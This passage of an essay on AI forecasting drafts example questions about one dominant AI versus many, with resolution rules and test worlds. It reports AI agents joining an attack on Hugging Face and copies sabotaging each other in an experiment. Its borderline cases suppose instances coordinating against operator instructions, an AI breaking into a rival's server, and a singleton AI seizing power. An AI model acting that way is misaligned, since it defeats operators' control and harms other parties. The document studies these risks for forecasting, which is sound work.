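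Conflict among AIs is also ambiguous evidence, because Bostrom's singleton can contain independent agents with their own goals. A ruling AI might let lesser systems fight over things it doesn't care about. In the one-state test world, two ministries' AIs could sabotage each other for years without threatening the government's control. Coders should therefore also record whether anyone outside a fight had the power to stop it. A long, destructive war between AIs that nobody could stop would be strong evidence against a singleton, but even many small fights would be almost no evidence if a higher authority could end them at any time.

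## A worked set of questions on one AI versus many

A quiet year, a long lead or a set of similar answers could each fit several kinds of world, so a forecaster needs to ask several questions and interpret the results together. The five questions below are illustrations, and no platform hosts them. Three ask about developments before 2031, one about clashes before 2036, and one about a singleton before 2045.

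Four rules apply to all of them:

- All dates and times are in Coordinated Universal Time.
- Two developers or operators count as one if the same person, company or government can decide which models they train and who may run them.
- The "five leading developers" are those with the best models on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
- On the day of a reading, the resolver saves the source in two public web archives and publishes a cryptographic hash of the file. The saved copy decides the answer, even if the source changes later.

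### The lead question

Saved copies matter because old scores on the index change. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In a later Epoch AI table, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.29 to 161.00, and in one that ran to August, Claude Fable 5 led again by 162.48 to 161.71. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new models and benchmarks can shift the score of a model whose own results haven't changed.

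Small shifts in scores can change a lead by months. Suppose a developer's lead runs from the release of its earliest model that no rival has matched. In the August table, OpenAI's o3 led every rival from 16 April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, or 216 days, though its closest rival was only 0.13 points behind. In the earlier table, xAI's Grok 4 tied with o3, so the lead ran only from the release of OpenAI's next model on 10 June, or 161 days. A six-month threshold falls between these figures, so the question also needs a margin.

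| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Headline | Will one AI developer be at least six months ahead of all others before 2031? |
| Yes if | The same developer has a lead of at least 183 days on two quarterly readings in a row. The lead runs from the release of its earliest model that scores more than one point above every rival's best model. If no rival is left, the developer meets the condition. |
| Definitions | One point is a twentieth of the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model counts for every organisation that can run it without its developer's permission. |
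| Source and deadline | The index at noon on the first day of each quarter, from 1 April 2027 to 1 October 2030 |
| Resolver | Two platform administrators, and a third if they disagree |
| Void if | Fewer than 10 of the 15 readings exist, whatever they show |
| Borderline case 1 | A rival released a stronger model last week, but it has results on only three benchmarks and the index requires four. It doesn't count yet. If the rival really has caught up, the next reading will normally show it. |
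| Borderline case 2 | The leader lets anyone download its best model. Its lead with that model ends the same day. |

A point needs a definition because the index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI currently sets those two models at 130 and 150 but may change these values.

With the margin, the second-longest lead in the August table, after GPT-4's, was 130 days, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI led Anthropic by 166 to 164 in September 2026. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress. A six-month lead would therefore be unusual but possible, since GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023.

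Downloadable models would have to fall behind too. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, and in October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A version of the question about countries would need a higher threshold, because Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and at one point by 14.

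The index's main weakness is that it covers only models outsiders can test, so a developer could hide a longer lead. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean useful ability, let alone power. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's top two models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### The coordination question

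Obedience to orders is weak evidence about whether copies of an AI are one agent, so this question counts only actions that go against instructions. In the largest known case, about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Headline | Will at least 10,000 instances of one model act together against their operators' instructions before 2031? |
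| Yes if | At least 10,000 instances take part in one action that breaks their instructions, and they follow a common plan or exchange messages about it. |
| Definitions | An instance is a running copy with its own context. A copy that restarts with its old memory counts once. Versions that the same developer fine-tuned from one model count as that model. |
| Source and deadline | A public report, published before 2032, by investigators who had access to the logs and don't work for the developer |
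| Resolver | Three people who know how AI agents work and have no bet on the question |
| Void if | On 1 January 2029, fewer than three of the five leading developers let outside investigators inspect their agents' logs. This applies whatever has happened by then. |
| Borderline case 1 | Twelve thousand customers each tell a copy to sell the same share, and all the copies sell within a minute. This doesn't count, because each copy followed its own instructions. |
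| Borderline case 2 | Fifteen thousand instances read a forbidden message board, and 9,000 of them join an attack. This doesn't count, because reading isn't taking part. |

The threshold is about 14 times the July figure, so a repeat of that case wouldn't meet it. The threshold is still only 1% of a fleet of a million copies.

A lack of reports means little if nobody can see the logs. The resolver checks access on a fixed date, whatever has happened by then, so that the voiding rule doesn't push forecasts towards Yes.

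The question misses coordination that operators allow. A developer that gave its AIs permission to do whatever they thought best could lose control of them even if they never broke an instruction.

### The preferences question

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Headline | Will AI models from different developers agree much more in their preferences at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026? |
| Yes if | Average corrected agreement, over all pairs of models, reaches the threshold from the pilot test. |
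| Definitions | The test uses the most capable model that each of the five leading developers sells on 31 December 2030. It has 5,000 secret choices, and 1,000 of them name who gets what. Each choice appears in three phrasings, in both orders and within three tasks. Chance agreement is 50%. |
| Source and deadline | Results that a university group, named at launch, publishes before 1 July 2031. The group publishes a hash of the list of choices at launch. |
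| Resolver | The same group, with a second group to check the calculation |
| Void if | The list leaks before the test, or fewer than three independent developers have a model on sale |
| Borderline case 1 | A model refuses to answer 30% of the items. Each refusal counts as half an agreement, the same as a coin flip. |
| Borderline case 2 | Two developers sell adapted versions of the same downloadable model. They count once, and the next developer on the index takes the free place. |

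No published figure for late 2026 uses this scale, so the group would have to test current models before launch. Suppose that models from different developers agree on 75% of choices, which gives a corrected score of 0.50. Suppose also that each model agrees with itself on 90% of choices when the task changes, a score of 0.80 and a reasonable ceiling. The threshold would be halfway between them:

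(0.50 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.65.

To reach 0.65, models would have to agree on 82.5% of choices. The standard error for a pair is about 0.01, so sampling error would almost never produce a rise of 0.15. Models could also reach 0.65 while still agreeing with each other less than each agrees with itself. If the pilot put the scores for agreement between models and self-agreement within 0.1 of each other, the models would already be nearly as alike as the test could measure, and the author should drop the question.

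Even a clear Yes would show only what the models say they prefer, which may have little effect on what they do when they have something to gain.

### The conflict question

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Headline | Will AI systems of different operators clash at least five times in one calendar year before 2036, against their operators' instructions? |
| Yes if | A public register lists at least five such clashes in any one year from 2027 to 2035. |
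| Definitions | In a clash, one operator's AIs disable, destroy or lock out another operator's AIs or their work for at least 24 hours. All acts between the same two operators within 30 days count as one clash. Games and experiments don't count. |
| Source and deadline | The register as it stands on 1 July 2036 |
| Resolver | Three trained coders, at least two of whom must find that the attacker's operator neither ordered nor allowed the attack |
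| Void if | From 2031 to 2035, the register's monitors catch fewer than half of the clashes that a separate team stages, whatever the register shows |
| Borderline case 1 | A company tells its AI to win customers by lawful means, and the AI breaks into a rival's server and locks out the rival's AI. This counts, because the company chose the goal but didn't allow the means. |
| Borderline case 2 | Two copies that work for one company delete each other's files. This doesn't count, because they have the same operator. |

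The 30-day rule is necessary because a thousand copies could commit a thousand hostile acts in a minute. The current number of clashes is probably zero or close to it, because the target in July 2026 was a company, not a rival's AIs, and the copies that sabotaged each other at Anthropic were in an experiment. One clash could be an accident, but five in a year would suggest a regular problem. Five also seems possible, since the copies in the experiment started fighting without being told to.

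Even monitors that pass the test could miss many clashes. If they catch half, a year with ten clashes has only about a 62% chance of producing at least five entries in the register.

The larger weakness is that operators can lie. A state that ordered an attack would have a strong reason to blame its AI, and the coders might believe it. People with money on the question could also cause clashes. Gil describes a market on how many tweets the rapper Soulja Boy would post in a week, where deleted tweets lowered the count. Someone paid him to delete tweets, and several traders made more than $10,000.

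### The singleton question

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Headline | Will a singleton that relies on advanced AI form before 2045? |
| Yes if | For at least 12 months in a row before the deadline, one agency uses advanced AI to hold enough power to stop any state, company or AI from displacing it, and to impose decisions on arms, territory and taxes on all of them. |
| Definitions | The agency can be an AI, a government or an agreement that no party can leave. Advanced AI can do at least 95% of the jobs that people can do remotely, at least as well as professionals. If no such AI exists in time, the answer is No. |
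| Source and deadline | A panel's published report, based on evidence available before 2046 |
| Resolver | Nine people from at least five countries, with no bets on the question. Six must vote for Yes, and otherwise the answer is No. |
| Void if | Fewer than six members can vote |
| Borderline case 1 | Every major state signs a treaty that limits AI training, but each can leave with six months' notice. The answer is No. |
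| Borderline case 2 | Three AIs enforce an agreement on each other and on every government, and none of them can leave it. The answer is Yes. |

This question has no numerical baseline, but the present answer is clearly No, since the United States, China and Russia can each refuse the others' demands. Forecasts of 33% at Metaculus and 64% at Manifold use different tests, but they suggest that many people think a singleton is possible.

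The panel can weigh evidence that no dataset covers, but it could miss a singleton that hides. A singleton could also pressure the panel's members or stop them from meeting, and the question would then resolve as No or void when the answer should be Yes.

### Results in the six test worlds

The descriptions of the test worlds leave out some facts needed to answer these questions. The answers in the table assume that the supplier's model is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the best public models in the ruler, pact and competition worlds are within two months of each other. In the ruler and pact worlds, tens of thousands of instances of at least one ruling AI ignore their makers' orders. In the competition world, groups of a few hundred copies sabotage rivals without permission six times in a year. AIs otherwise follow their operators' instructions, and the dates in each question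 fit the world it is applied to. "Open" means that either answer is possible.

| Test world | Lead | Coordination | Preferences | Conflict | Singleton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruler | No | Yes | open | No | Yes |
| Supplier | Yes | No | open | No | No |
| Shared model | No | No | open | No | No |
| Pact | No | Yes | open | No | Yes |
| One state | Yes | No | void | No | Yes |
| Competition | No | No | open | Yes | No |

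No single question separates the one-state world from all the others, but it is the only world where the lead question and the singleton question both resolve Yes. The lead question also resolves Yes in the supplier world, and the singleton question also resolves Yes in the ruler and pact worlds. Only in the supplier world does the lead question resolve Yes and the singleton question No. The shared-model world is the only one where all four questions resolve No.

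Every question has the same answer in the ruler world and the pact world. To tell the two apart, the panel could also be asked how many AIs or governments would have to agree before the ruling agency changed a major policy. The answer is one in the ruler world and several in the pact world.

The preferences question doesn't distinguish between the test worlds, because they differ in who holds power, not in the AIs' preferences. It might still help with forecasting if people who expect a singleton also expect AI preferences to converge.

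Some of these patterns are unreliable. If the AIs in the competition world avoided conflict, the answers would match those for the shared-model world. The questions also cover different years, so a Yes on the lead in 2029 could refer to a developer that no longer matters in 2044. Platforms could reduce this problem by reissuing the first four questions every few years with the same wording.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

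The singleton question can resolve Yes only if advanced AI exists, so the probability of Yes can't exceed the probability of advanced AI by the same date. The limit is slightly stricter here. The singleton has to use advanced AI for 12 months before 2045, which means that the AI must exist before 2044:

P(singleton before 2045) ≤ P(advanced AI before 2044).

Forecasting 30% for the singleton and 20% for advanced AI would therefore be a mistake, but the numbers would be consistent if the singleton question were void without advanced AI.

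A later deadline can't lower the probability that a singleton has formed by then, but it could lower the probability that one exists on that date, since a singleton might collapse.

Forecasts on different questions should also be consistent with each other. If a forecaster puts the chance of a six-month lead at 15%, and the chance of a singleton at 40% with that lead and 10% without it, their overall forecast for a singleton has to be 14.5%.

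A platform could run these checks automatically and show forecasters any conflict before they submit.

### A trial before launch

Two people who didn't write the questions should resolve them independently, using invented histories of about a page each. Forty histories would be a reasonable start. A third person writes the histories and makes at least half of them borderline cases under the definitions, because almost any wording works in an easy case. That person records the intended answers before the resolvers start. The resolvers then mark each question Yes, No or void and note which sentence of the rules decided it.

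The author rewrites any wording on which the resolvers disagree. For example, an early draft of the coordination question might say only "at least 10,000 instances". In one history, investigators count 11,000, including 3,000 copies that crashed and restarted. One resolver answers Yes, and the other counts 8,000 and answers No. The sentence about restarted copies would prevent this disagreement.

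The author should also rewrite the question if the resolvers agree with each other but not with the intended answer, or if they give the same answer but base it on different sentences. After a rewrite, the trial needs new resolvers and new histories, since the first pair have learned what the author meant.

A trial like this might have caught the problems in a bet that Gil describes. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, it was unclear whether "regularly" referred to the last part of the period or to any part of it, and whether one candidate, a test kitchen that initially gave its food away, counted as selling it. An arbiter had to decide, and was still unsure of the decision afterwards.

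Even if the resolvers agree on all 40 histories, they could still disagree on up to about 7% of similar cases. Offering rewards for finding faults would be a cheap way to extend the trial. Gil notes that Polymarket has offered hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in its criteria.

### Clarifications after launch

Someone will eventually find a case that the trial missed. Any clarification can move the forecast, so the procedure should make it hard to favour one side:

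1. Requests are public and describe a type of case without naming the companies or countries involved.
2. The person who answers has no forecast or bet on the question and doesn't look at the current forecast.
3. That person also considers the case with the parties swapped, and the ruling has to be the same.
4. A clarification can choose between readings that the text allows, but it can't add a condition or change a clear rule, even one that gives a silly result.
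5. Clarifications cover only future events. If the event may already have happened, the resolver decides the case at the end, using the text as it stood on the day of the event.

The fifth rule would have barred Polymarket's note on Strategy's bitcoin sale, which came after the company had disclosed the sale. The first rule is the weakest, because people can often guess which company a request is about.

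If the wording is badly wrong, the author needs a new question. Gil lists three things a platform can do with the old one: cancel it, run it alongside the new one, or close it to new forecasts and later score it by its original rules. Closing it is usually the fairest, because people who read the old text carefully still get the score they earned. If the text contradicts itself, nobody can apply the original rules, so the platform should cancel the question.

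### If a source is discontinued

A question should list its fallback sources in order, because the choice of source can decide the winner. In the second half of November 2026, Google had the top model on Arena's text list, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new set of 206 professional tasks. The lead question could fall back first on a successor from Epoch AI, then on the general index from Artificial Analysis. The one-point margin carries over to any index that lists both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If a fallback doesn't list both, the reading counts as missing.

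The other questions depend more on people than on a published index. A second institution should hold the secret list of preference items, and a new team could continue the conflict register if the coding rules are public. The panel needs a written method for replacing members, since few of those named in 2026 will still be available in 2046.

A source might also disappear because of the event it was meant to detect. A government that took over every developer would probably end public testing, and the missing readings could void the lead question when the answer should be Yes. Saved readings would only partly solve this. The first ten would be complete in July 2029, so the question could still resolve if testing ended after that, but a lead that began once testing had ended would go unrecorded.
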